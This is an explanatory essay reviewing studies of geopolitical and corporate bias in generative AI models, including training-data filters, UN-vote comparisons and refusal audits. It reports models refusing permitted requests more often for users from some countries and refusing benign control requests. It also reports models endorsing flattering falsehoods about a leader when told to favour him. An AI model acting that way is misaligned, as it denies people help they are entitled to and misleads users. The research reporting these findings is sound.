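# Geopolitical, institutional and corporate sources of bias in generative AI, and its alignment with Global South perspectives

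## The claim and how a generative model is made

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other media in response to a request. The most widely used are chatbots that run on large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, make most of the large models that people elsewhere use. Critics argue that these systems reflect the outlook of the countries, institutions and companies behind them, and that they serve the Global South poorly. The Global South broadly means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and the Pacific. Bias here means a consistent lean in a model's answers, which can exist without any false statement or intent to mislead.

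### The complaint in one study

*Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), by two researchers at South African universities, makes the complaint concrete. Between September 2025 and February 2026, they gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, all made by American companies. Two prompts asked the chatbot to continue a story. In one, a character gets out of bed, and in the other, the character collects a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification, and can't wait to tell the family. They ran both prompts with twelve names that suggest different racial, ethnic and gender communities, such as Mthokozisi Sithole, Trevino Naidoo and Schalk, an Afrikaner man's name. Four more prompts asked about development, including "How can African countries achieve development?" In total, the chatbots produced 96 stories and 16 answers.

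Characters with Black African names tended to live in or near townships, the under-resourced districts to which apartheid confined Black South Africans, and their stories tended to involve family sacrifice and hardship to overcome. Afrikaner men had plans, like Schalk in one ChatGPT story, who follows a timetable that runs from thanking his teachers to joining the engineering society at university. Women had richer feelings than men but fewer projects. The answers on development listed the standard factors of mainstream development economics, such as governance, infrastructure and human capital. When the prompt asked how the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds differ, no chatbot mentioned the historian Walter Rodney's 1972 theory that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment. The economist Dambisa Moyo's case against aid came up in one of sixteen answers, and only to show that a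 debate exists. McKenna and Tshuma call this bias insidious because the prose is fluent and sympathetic, which gives students little reason to question it.

The study is small, and McKenna and Tshuma describe its findings as "analytically suggestive rather than definitive". They collected only one output for each combination of name, prompt and chatbot, so they could not measure how much the stories vary when the same prompt is repeated. Some of their sharpest contrasts also appear to compare answers to different prompts. Mthokozisi straightens his sheets and whispers an affirmation to himself, whereas Schalk draws up his timetable after collecting his certificate, an event that invites planning whatever the character's name. McKenna and Tshuma report that the pattern held across the whole set but give no counts. They also did not ask about the development of another region, such as Europe,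 which would have shown whether the chatbots name theorists more freely there. The pattern is still plausible, and many users in Africa would recognise the worry. McKenna and Tshuma argue that the pattern arises because writing from the Global North dominates the training text, making African thought statistically improbable. Prompts alone cannot test this explanation, because it is a claim about how companies make models.

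### From web page to chatbot

People decide much of what a model will contain before training starts. Most companies do not publish this work, so the clearest view comes from a model whose makers published every step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The team collected web pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and added academic PDFs, computer code, mathematical writing and the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia.

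The team then used software to remove spam and repetitive pages, and a language classifier to keep only documents with English text. Together these filters cut the pool of web pages by 84.6 per cent, to about 38.8 billion documents. Because this figure combines the spam, repetition and language filters, it does not measure how much non-English writing was removed. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion documents, which a second classifier scored for quality. The team had trained that classifier with instructions, chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as examples of good text, and a general sample of web text as examples of bad text. To decide how much of each topic to include, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and worked out which mixture would do best on a set of tests. The chosen mixture gave far more weight to science, mathematics and software than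 the web does.

This procedure can introduce a geographic slant even though none of its steps refers to a country. It keeps pages that are in English and gives more weight to those that resemble the chosen examples or belong to topics that raise test scores. African writing can therefore end up underrepresented even if the researchers who picked the examples and tests held no view about Africa.

In pretraining, the model adjusts billions of internal numbers until it predicts this text well. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by a shorter round on material rich in mathematics, code and question-answering. Engineers' choices at this stage concern size, speed and hardware more than content, but the cost limits who can make them. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that renting the computing for their larger model, 1,024 specialised chips for 56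 days, would cost about $2.75 million, excluding earlier research.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into a chat model. Ettinger and colleagues on the Olmo team did this in three steps that are now common: the model learns to imitate example answers, then learns from pairs in which one answer is better than the other, and then is trained on scored tasks. At each step, somebody has to decide what a good answer looks like. Many companies pay people to write or rank answers, then use those judgments to train a reward model, which can score far more answers than people can. The Olmo team also used synthetic examples written by other models. The new model could pick up those models' biases along with their skills.

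Companies that sell chatbots also set rules on what the model may say about elections, wars, religion or living politicians, and their post-training teams turn these rules into examples and ratings. They also write a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the user's first message. Many run safety filters, which are separate classifiers that can block a request or an answer. Policy, legal and safety staff at the developer usually control the rules and filters, but a business in Lagos or Jakarta that builds a service on an American model can often write its own system prompt.

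The context accompanying a prompt can change a model's answer considerably. When McKenna and Tshuma entered the name Sioux McKenna without context, ChatGPT placed the character in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna repeated the prompt from her own account, the character became a South African higher-education researcher with a cup of rooibos tea. The model need not have been retrained between the two attempts, since information about the user could replace the default. This suggests that some of what looks like missing knowledge reflects which knowledge the system draws on first.

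Most of the people who make these choices work in the developer country. Ettinger and colleagues list nine institutions, all in the United States or Canada. The main exception is data labelling. Arun (2025) points out in a book review, *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, that poorly paid Kenyan workers labelled data to make ChatGPT less violent, sexist and racist in dominant languages, and that the model is unlikely to be proficient in the workers' own languages. People in the Global South therefore help produce the models, but typically by applying standards that others have written.

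It is hard to establish how far this holds across the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored developers out of 100 on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and from first-time entrants such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the use of their models after release. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the best of the 13 companies in the index scored around 75 and a middle group around 35. For many commercial models, outsiders cannot find out who chose the training text or who wrote the instructions for the raters.

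### Why critics call the bias structural

Two of the main texts in this critique date from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and deal mostly with lending apps, facial recognition and automated decisions by governments. Their arguments apply to language models by extension.

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) starts from coloniality, the patterns of power between coloniser and colonised that outlast colonial rule, and describes three forms of it in present-day AI. In algorithmic oppression, automated decisions further subordinate groups that already have low standing. In algorithmic exploitation, companies take cheap labour and knowledge from "ghost workers" who label training data, many of them in formerly colonised places. Companies also experiment where the law is weak. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017,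 partly because data protection was looser there than in Britain. In algorithmic dispossession, rules and policies concentrate power and assets in few hands. The paper grants that labelling work also brings income and flexibility. It calls the problem structural because AI companies work through institutions and values that persist from the colonial past and that few people in the field question.

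Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, argues that governments drove the old colonialism by force, while today's technology monopolies, such as Facebook, Google and Uber, extend their control through digital infrastructure in pursuit of profit. They take behavioural data and, through digital lending, money. She illustrates the attitude behind this with Facebook's 2016 announcement that it would map the population density of most of Africa, which made an American company the authority on where Africans live. In her account, the tools are biased because their makers, mostly white, middle-class men from the Global North, build in their own assumptions. Importing these tools then holds back local ones, and she cites an estimate that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of the software it uses. She objects to the business model rather than to AI itself or to Western AI, and she praises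 a Kenyan researcher's system for spotting disease in cassava plants.

The communication scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias make the widest claim, in work that began with *Data colonialism* (2018), that corporations now appropriate human life in the form of data much as empires appropriated land. The aim, they write in *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), is still to acquire "territory" from which capital can extract value. In Truthout's *AI Companies Want to Colonize Our Data. Here’s How We Stop Them*, they compare generative AI companies to the British colonisers who declared Australia *terra nullius*, no one's land, although people had lived there for millennia. On this view, the companies treat emails, photographs and videos as a resource without an owner, and all of human culture as raw material. Couldry and Mejias accept that this happens to users in Ohio as well as in Accra,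 but they told Anna D’Alton of the LSE Review of Books in 2024 that the damage falls hardest on colonialism's traditional victims.

Arun is sympathetic but finds the comparison with land misleading, because data have no raw form. Somebody has to sort people into categories before a dataset exists, and the harm often lies in that sorting. She compares it to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers. Her point matters for bias because taking a resource from someone does not by itself explain why a chatbot misdescribes them. The two complaints are also in tension, since one is that companies take too much from the Global South and the other is that the models contain too little of it. McKenna and Tshuma try to join them with the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni's idea that the world's division of intellectual labour has used African scholars as suppliers of raw material while theory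 stayed in Europe and North America. On this reading, African names and lives enter the training text, but the notions of progress or ambition that organise them come from elsewhere.

These writers agree that nobody should expect the bias to go away as the technology improves. McKenna and Tshuma distinguish a system that gives biased answers because it is broken from one that does so while working as designed, reproducing the regularities of its training text. If they are right, correcting single answers will achieve little, and rival companies' models should have similar biases. The four chatbots in their study gave near-identical answers on how aid organisations should work, but shared web text, similar post-training or similar company rules would each produce that agreement. Calling the bias "structural" means that it goes beyond individual mistakes, but does not identify which stage of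 making a model causes it.

### Whose perspective

"Global South" is a political grouping whose membership is disputed. China is a difficult case because its government presents the country as part of the Global South, while its companies build some of the most widely used models. "Perspective" is even less precise and covers at least four things that can differ from one another.

A Global South perspective can mean the position of a government. At the 2019 summit of the G20, the club of large economies, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows. Mohamed and colleagues cite the refusal as evidence that the declaration did not represent these countries' concerns. The refusal shows what the three governments wanted, but researchers need surveys to find out what the public thinks. In a case Birhane discusses, Kenya's government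 backed a national biometric identity scheme, even though ethnic and religious minorities who had long struggled to get the required documents risked losing access to jobs and travel. A chatbot that repeated the government's case would reflect a Kenyan perspective but leave out the views of the Kenyans most at risk.

Local knowledge is different because it can be right or wrong. Birhane cites research on breast cancer in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. Mammograms do little to reduce deaths there, and self-examination and clinical examination serve women better. A chatbot that recommended mammograms everywhere would be applying advice that is sound in rich countries to places where it does not fit. Finally, language carries no fixed opinion. A model may express a thoroughly American view in good Swahili,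 or give an accurate account of Kenyan politics in English even though it handles Swahili badly.

One objection is that if governments, publics and scholars across more than a hundred countries disagree, there is no Global South view for a model to miss. Even the thinkers whose absence McKenna and Tshuma regret disagree with one another. Rodney blamed colonial capitalism for African poverty, while Moyo, a critic of aid, looks to markets for a way out. It is equally hard to say who may speak for the South. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026), a critique of how chatbots concentrate power, is by four researchers who grew up in the Global South and now all work in the United States.

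The critics had much of their answer ready before anyone raised the point about chatbots. Mohamed and colleagues warn that divisions such as "North and South" can reduce real lives to crude binaries, and list "speaking for the oppressed" among the pitfalls of their own theory. Birhane, writing about approaches to AI ethics, calls plurality "a desirable strength" and argues that a single framework for every context would itself impose one worldview. On this answer, the problem is that models narrow the range of views people encounter. A student who asks how African countries can develop should learn how Rodney, Moyo and the World Bank disagree, but at present mostly gets the World Bank's view.

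This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but it means that anyone who wants to measure the narrowing must name a country, a group and a topic. A result for Nigerian survey respondents will not carry over to Bolivian miners or to the Indian foreign ministry. The four authors' careers also weaken an argument that critics sometimes make from a laboratory's location. If people who work in the United States can hold views from the Global South, then a laboratory's addresses are weak evidence of what its staff believe.

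### Three claims

Much of the public argument runs together three claims that call for different evidence.

The first claim is that models favour some countries over others. Researchers can test this from outside by asking many models the same questions. *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ülgen, 2025) put ten contentious prompts on international relations to five American, French and Chinese models, and found that their worldviews often, though not always, matched the developer's country. But answers from Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, described Russia's concerns over NATO enlargement as "not entirely valid" in English and "reasonable" in Chinese. The company was the same in both cases, so something about the language of the prompt made the difference. Ten prompts that each demand a firm position can show that such differences exist, but they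 are weak evidence of how common the differences are in ordinary use.

The second claim is that a particular stage of production causes the bias. Comparing finished chatbots cannot test this, because every stage has already affected their output. Researchers need to change one thing and hold the rest constant, by comparing a base model with the chat model made from it, adding or removing a body of text before training, or running the same model with and without a filter. The remedy also depends on the stage, since a company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon but needs months and millions of dollars to pretrain a model again.

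The third claim is that the result disadvantages the Global South. It needs evidence on whether people there get worse information, more refusals or a poorer account of their own history than users elsewhere, and whether they are worse off as a result. Neither of the other claims implies it. A model could side with the United States against China on every question without affecting a farmer in Zambia. A model that favours no country could still serve Hausa speakers badly.

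## Which countries models favour

Researchers have four main ways to test whether models favour some countries. They make a model choose between two countries or two national accounts of an event, ask it about politicians, compare its answers with those of survey respondents or United Nations delegates, or swap the nationalities in a request and count refusals. These tests measure different things, and a model can favour a country in one and disfavour it in another.

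### Politicians and disputed history

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) tested how 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in ordinary use, in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model first answered a plain request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model read that answer and rated what its writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The researchers didn't ask for an opinion in the first request, so any lean has to come from the model's description. They also tagged each figure by political position, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the scores for each tag.

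Both the language of the prompt and the developer's region changed the scores. A single axis, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian towards the conservative end. Western models gave relatively high scores to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arab countries scored the same figures lower. Differences were even larger between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The American models gave higher scores to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the figures the Chinese models scored higher were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This last comparison shows how much the answers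 given to users in Shanghai and Chicago may differ, but not how much of the difference comes from the company, because the language changes too.

The study covers little of the Global South. It includes no model from Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and its two Arab models come from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both wealthy Gulf states. The sample also includes only politicians with a Wikipedia summary in all six languages, which favours those with an international profile over those who matter mainly at home.

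In March 2025, for *Do Language Models Favor Their Home Countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Grok, the French company Mistral's model and China's DeepSeek to rate six leaders on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. The scale ran from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable), and each model gave between 1,200 and 10,000 responses. All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy above neutral overall, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump below it. Every model except DeepSeek also rated Xi Jinping below neutral. DeepSeek's ratings of Xi and of China rose further when the questions were in Chinese.

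This lean towards home countries is limited. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the Western models did, but it consistently rated Macron above Xi, and it rated Taiwan and Japan highest of the places on the list. Mistral's model rated Macron no higher than its rivals did. Grok was very favourable to Zelenskyy even though Elon Musk, who heads the company that makes Grok, was publicly criticising him at the time.

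Chang and colleagues also tested whether such biases could mislead users. They instructed DeepSeek and GPT-4o to hold a given opinion of a leader, then asked how far the models agreed with false statements. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Putin rides bears. The experiment shows that an instructed opinion affects a model's judgments of fact, but it does not show whether the much milder default ratings have the same effect.

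The results are starker when models are asked to choose between two countries' positions on a historical event. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) uses 109 episodes from conflicts between the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, such as the First Opium War. For each episode, the model saw a neutral description and the two countries' positions, without labels, and had to say which position was correct, or that both were equally correct or both wrong. In disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o mini chose the American position 81 per cent of the time and the Chinese one 19 per cent. GigaChat-Max, made in Russia, chose the American position 71 per cent of the time. It also preferred the American position to the Soviet one in 64 per cent of cases, the opposite of what a bias towards its home country would predict. Alibaba's Qwen2.5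 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had only small preferences for the American side, and most often answered that both positions were equally correct.

These preferences changed with the country labels. When Salnikov and colleagues added the name of the country behind each position, GigaChat's choices of the American side fell from 71 to 14 per cent, and "equally correct" became its usual answer. When they attached the wrong country's name to each position, GPT-4o mini's American share dropped to 26 per cent, and its share of "both incorrect" rose from zero to 43 per cent. Neither a simple preference for the label "USA" nor a steady preference for the American argument would produce this pattern. The figures for the United States and China also come from 14 episodes, each put to the model three times. The researchers used language models to draft some of the positions and then edited them, so the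 American position may sometimes have been better written. It may also sometimes have been more accurate, and the design does not separate national bias from a correct judgment about what happened. Salnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their four powers leave out the Global South, and that their sources describe the Korean War from American and British perspectives rather than Korean ones.

### Votes at the United Nations

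Tests that match a model to real people or governments avoid some of these problems because they compare its answers with an existing record. With an opinion survey, researchers give the model the questionnaire and find which group's average answers are closest to its own. The match is only meaningful if the model answers consistently. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Biases in Large Language Models*, gave four models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, to see whether they sided with men or women. Qwen named immigrants among the people it would not want as neighbours, then gave a conflicting answer on whether employers should put citizens ahead of immigrants. When answers conflict like this, the group a model appears to match depends on which questions the researchers included. Adding or removing a neutral option can also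 change the result considerably.

Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4o mini to vote on 5,602 United Nations General Assembly roll calls from 1946 to 2012, acting as the delegate of an unnamed country. They compared the models' votes with those of real delegations using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of one means perfect agreement and zero means no more than chance. All four models agreed most with delegates from Latin America and from West and Central Africa. The agreement was modest even for Gemini, the closest match, whose kappa with the delegations it agreed with most was usually between 0.2 and 0.35. The United States ranked 181st of 200 delegations in agreement with Gemini.

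In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the full texts of 5,555 UN General Assembly resolutions adopted without a unanimous vote between 1946 and 2025. Chupilkin instructed each model not to assume that it represented any country and to judge the text "based only on its substantive content".

| Model | Share of all resolutions supported | Share supported where the US voted no and China and Russia (or the USSR) voted yes | Closest permanent member of the Security Council, 2001–2025 |
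|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 96.1% | Russia |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5% | 83.4% | Russia |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 65.2% | Russia |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 36.1% | France |

The support rates of the three American models resemble those of large Southern states: Mexico supported 92.6 per cent of these resolutions, Indonesia 91.4, Brazil 87.5 and India 82.6. Simple agreement can mislead here, however. A program that answered "support" to everything would agree with Mexico on more than nine resolutions out of ten without having read any of them. (Its kappa would be exactly zero, which is the reason for using that measure.)

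Chupilkin therefore also used a method from political science that places every voter on a line. It assumes that a voter's inclination to support a resolution equals βθ plus random noise, where θ is the voter's position on the line and β is how strongly the resolution divides one end from the other. Two cut-off points divide the result into opposition, abstention and support. When votes on a resolution do not follow the usual line-up of states, β is close to zero and the resolution barely affects any voter's estimated position. The method finds the positions and βs that together best fit the recorded votes.

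On this line, all four models were farther from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council in the years since 2001. GPT-5's average distance was 2.41 from the United States and 0.25 from Russia, on a scale where one unit is a standard deviation across all voters. This comparison covers only the five permanent members, so Russia was not necessarily the closest country overall. Measured by simple agreement, the three American models were closest to China among those five, and GPT-5's closest match among all countries was Timor-Leste.

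The content of the resolutions may explain this pattern. All four models supported a 2020 resolution on the right to food, which passed by 187 votes to 2 with the United States against, and a 2024 resolution on rural poverty, which 52 states opposed. Such resolutions combine aims that few people dispute with contested provisions on trade, finance or technology transfer. Governments vote on the whole text and consider their alliances and legal obligations. A model instructed to ignore national interests tends to endorse the stated aims.

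This is evidence against the broadest form of the critics' complaint, because the American models are much closer to Southern governments than to Washington on formal diplomatic positions. But every resolution in Chupilkin's set had already won a majority in an Assembly where most members are from the Global South, so models that tended to approve any official-sounding text would produce much the same result. Approval is not automatic, since DeepSeek opposed 45 per cent of the texts. Testing the same models on rejected proposals, or on resolutions rewritten to say the opposite, would show how much of the agreement depends on content. The agreement is also with governments rather than publics. A model can support a resolution on rural poverty while still giving students the mainstream development advice that McKenna and Tshuma found in chatbots' answers.

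In both UN studies, which use different prompts, Gemini does not vote like the United States and DeepSeek does not vote like China. The results differ for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o mini showed slight agreement with the United States and marked disagreement with China, whereas GPT-5's votes were far from those of the United States. The difference could come from the newer model or the new prompt, and Chupilkin collected only one answer per resolution, in English. It would therefore be unwise to generalise about a company's models from either result.

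### Who gets help

A refusal affects a user more directly than an opinion does. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026), a study from a team based mainly in Buenos Aires, measured whether models refuse people of some nationalities more than others when they ask for help with gaining or removing power. The study defines power as the capacity to get the outcomes one wants, so the requests cover careers and markets as well as government. Some requests would give the user power without taking it from anyone (self-empowerment), some would take power from another party without giving it to the user (disempowerment), and some would transfer power from another party to the user (power grabbing). The team wrote 576 such requests, none for harmful or illegal means, and 192 control requests that shift no power but often trigger refusals, such as requests for dark fiction.

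They put these to 24 models, 12 from American companies and 12 from Chinese ones. To test nationality, they stated the user's country in the system prompt and the other party's country in the request, then swapped the two. For example, an American user asks for help against a Chinese logistics supervisor in one version, and a Chinese user asks for help against an American supervisor in the other. Everything else stayed the same, so any consistent difference in refusals must come from the nationalities. The tests paired the United States and China with each other, and each of them with allies, rivals and neutral countries. An automated judge counted an answer as a refusal if it gave no significant help. On a sample of 60 answers, the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 88 per cent of the time.

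When the requests named no nationality, models refused 3.1 per cent of self-empowerment requests, 14.5 per cent of disempowerment requests and 23.6 per cent of power grabs. They refused 20.3 per cent of the controls.

Martorell and colleagues express the effect of nationality as an odds ratio. The odds of refusal are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing, so a refusal rate of 14.5 per cent gives odds of 0.145 ÷ 0.855, or about 0.170. An odds ratio of 0.83 multiplies these odds by 0.83, which gives 0.141. Dividing the new odds by one plus themselves (0.141 ÷ 1.141) gives the new refusal rate, about 12.3 per cent. An odds ratio of 1 would leave the rate unchanged. Statisticians often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplication then becomes addition. An odds ratio of 0.83 shifts the log-odds by about −0.19, whatever the initial refusal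 rate.

In the study's results for disempowerment, models refused less often when a user on China's side asked to weaken someone on the American side than when the roles were reversed, with a ratio of 0.83. The ratio for power grabs was 0.88, which was not statistically significant by the team's threshold. The pattern was clearer when the team compared the United States with all its counterparts together. Requests with an American on the losing side had lower odds of refusal than the same requests with an American as the user, with an odds ratio of 0.79 for disempowerment and 0.84 for power grabs. When nobody stood to lose, models were instead slightly more willing to help American users, especially if the other party came from a rival country. The team found no net lean for or against China, although models resisted Chinese users who wanted to take power from China's allies or from neutral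 countries.

These differences are small. Raw refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides differed by at most 1.7 percentage points for any type of request. That is less than the 2.2 points in the worked example, partly because the odds ratio describes a given model facing a given request, while the raw average includes many requests that models almost always accept. Two checks suggest that the differences are still real. Neither swapping two neutral nationalities nor swapping nationalities in the control requests produced a lean beyond chance. Some models leaned in opposite directions, so the average understates how much individual models leaned.

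Contrary to their expectations, Martorell and colleagues found no sign that models side with their developer's country. American and Chinese models leaned the same way on every type of request. The team calls these results preliminary. The requests were artificial, each conversation lasted one turn, and the models answered with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The main results held when the team weighted models by usage, but a single OpenAI model made up 40 per cent of the weight.

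A less prominent result may matter more for the Global South. Models refused more requests in every category, including the controls, when either party came from China or one of its allies. The countries on the Chinese side are poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions than those on the American side. A person from one of them may therefore face more refusals even for requests unrelated to power, but the study cannot show whether this is because of the country's alliances, its poverty or the sanctions. Comparing rich and poor countries with the same alliances would separate these possibilities.

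### Ranking countries and pricing lives

The strongest evidence that models are biased against the Global South comes from tests that force them to choose between places. Kerche and colleagues audited GPT-4o mini with 20.3 million paired comparisons, each asking which of two countries, cities or neighbourhoods better fitted a description. They concluded that the model systematically favours the Global North, a bias they call the "silicon gaze". In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds when the question is part of a writing task. They asked five models six questions about 15 countries, including which country has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. Each model answered each question directly, then while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

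Rankings changed far more with the task than with the wording. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task altered the ranking significantly in 37 per cent of comparisons, compared with 10 per cent for a paraphrase and 5 per cent for a change in the setting that controls randomness. On the subjective questions, the average gap between Northern and Southern countries moved by 1.9 places out of 15. All five models moved towards the South when writing the video script and towards the North when answering the bare question. Mistral, Qwen and Claude, made in three different countries, leaned towards the South overall on the subjective questions. The audit of GPT-4o mini may well be accurate for the question it used, but bare questions seem to produce answers near the Northern end of a model's range. Some answers that favour Northern countries are also factually correct, such as ranking Switzerland above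 Nigeria for life expectancy.

A second line of forced-choice research appears to show the reverse. In February 2025 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published *Utility Engineering*, a study of whether models have consistent preferences. In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the blogger Arctotherium called its results on lives in different countries especially striking. GPT-4o appeared to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese lives above American ones. If the figures are right, the model values people in several Southern countries more than people in its developer's country.

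The researchers repeatedly ask the model which of two outcomes it prefers, such as different numbers of people from two countries surviving a terminal illness. From these choices, they estimate a score, or utility, for each outcome. They then fit a curve for each country in which utility equals a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. The exchange rate is the number of lives from one country that yields the same utility as one life from another. If two countries share the same slope a, this rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a, so a difference in b of only 2.3 times a is enough for a rate of about ten to one. The slope is shallow when a model's choices depend little on how many people each option saves, and a shallow slope inflates the rate. A very high rate can therefore mean that the model largely ignored the number of lives, which is a different defect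 from valuing an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one.

The original question also did not state that the people in the other option would die. When an informal rerun of the released code added this statement to each option, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. The order stayed the same, with Nigeria above Japan and Japan above the United States. The original researchers have also reported that the rates come much closer to one when the model reasons before it answers.

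Trhlik and colleagues repeated the method on other models with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, and again varied the task. Broad priorities held steady, with saving a life still ranked above receiving money, but the exchange rates changed. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, and the order of outcomes involving human lives was among the least stable. These results are enough to reject any single figure for the value a model assigns to a Nigerian or an American life. They don't show whether GPT-4o's order of countries would stay the same across tasks, because GPT-4o was not among the models tested.

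Even a model that treats countries alike can appear to favour some of them. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) compares the price that models give for an hour's delay in each country with the size of that country's economy. Under one prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave $25 for most countries. The benchmark prices were lower for poorer countries, so the method classed 98.1 per cent of African countries as overvalued. Someone who values an hour of a person's time equally everywhere would call the flat price fair.

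Studies can also mistake a model's caution for an opinion. Himmelreich (2026) found an example in ethics, described in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* The phrase "Should I...?" triggered safety refusals that made GPT-4o appear to reject the utilitarian answer to the trolley problem, which is to divert a runaway tram, killing one person to save several. When Himmelreich asked whether diverting the tram was morally permissible, 99 per cent of the answers were utilitarian. A country study can make the same mistake if it scores refusals as disapproval or doesn't allow them.

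### What holds up

Findings that recur under different methods deserve more weight than any single score. The effect of language recurs in Buyl and colleagues' descriptions of politicians, Chang and colleagues' ratings of Xi, and the contrasting answers on NATO that Ülgen obtained from Qwen. A lean towards the developer's country also recurs, but on a narrower range of subjects. Chinese models treat Chinese leaders more favourably than American models do, but on UN resolutions, DeepSeek votes more like France than China. In PowerBench, the developer's country made no detectable difference to the direction of the lean. One possible reason is that companies take more care over answers about their own government than over answers about a UN resolution on outer space. Comparing base models with the chat models made from them can test part of that explanation.

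PowerBench has the best controls of these studies and tested the newest models, so the small lean it found against the United States is credible for the kind of request it used. Several of the opinion studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which their makers have since replaced. The exact percentages in those studies are now mainly of historical interest, but the weaknesses they exposed in the methods remain.

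Which side models favour changes with the task, so this work does not show that they consistently rank the Global South below the North. Models tend to favour the North in bare comparisons of places, but most of those tested side with the Southern majority on UN resolutions. Most of the tests also focus on the great powers. Salnikov and colleagues compare four of them, Chang and colleagues include no leader from Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and PowerBench sorts countries by how close they are to Washington or Beijing. These tests could therefore miss even a large bias in a dispute between Kenya and Britain, or between Bolivia and a foreign mining company.

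## What training data contain and what filters remove

Critics often say that models are biased against the Global South because people there have less writing online, so models learn less from them. Researchers can check whether there is less writing from these regions, because much of the training text comes from open web archives. It is much harder to test whether this shortage causes the biased answers, though several well-known studies assume it does.

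### From a newsroom in Mogadishu to a training set

Suppose a small news site in Mogadishu publishes a report in Somali about a dispute over port fees. The report has to get through several stages before a model can learn from it, and software makes nearly all the decisions.

Some local reporting goes out only on the radio or in private messaging groups, where web crawlers can't find it. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). Languages of low- and middle-income countries have few web pages relative to their number of speakers, even when hundreds of millions of people speak them.

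Next, a crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds, has to visit the site. Common Crawl cannot copy everything, so it chooses sites largely by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, tested this rule for the Common Crawl Foundation. In simulated crawls, visiting the most central sites first reached roughly half as many top-level domains (endings such as .so for Somalia, or .com) as visiting sites in random order. Many of these endings don't represent countries, so the result does not mean that half of all countries drop out. But a new site in Mogadishu with few links from abroad is the kind of site this rule reaches late.

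The rule does little to improve quality in return. When limited to a tenth of the pages, it collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as random order, depending on the classifier. Ostendorff estimates that each crawl examined missed tens of millions of good pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had.

Software then guesses the language of each page. FineWeb, a large English training set built from Common Crawl, keeps a page only if the software gives English a score of at least 0.65 (*GneissWeb*, 2025). The Somali report rightly fails this test, and can enter only through a multilingual collection such as FineWeb-2. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) took 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to work out where the owner was based, and ran ten common filters on another page from the same site. The language filters tended to give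 low scores to English pages from Asia, even after allowing for topic and length. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the pages did mix languages, but the software also mistook the names of local people, places and products for foreign text. An English version of the Somali report, if full of Somali names, could fail for the same reason.

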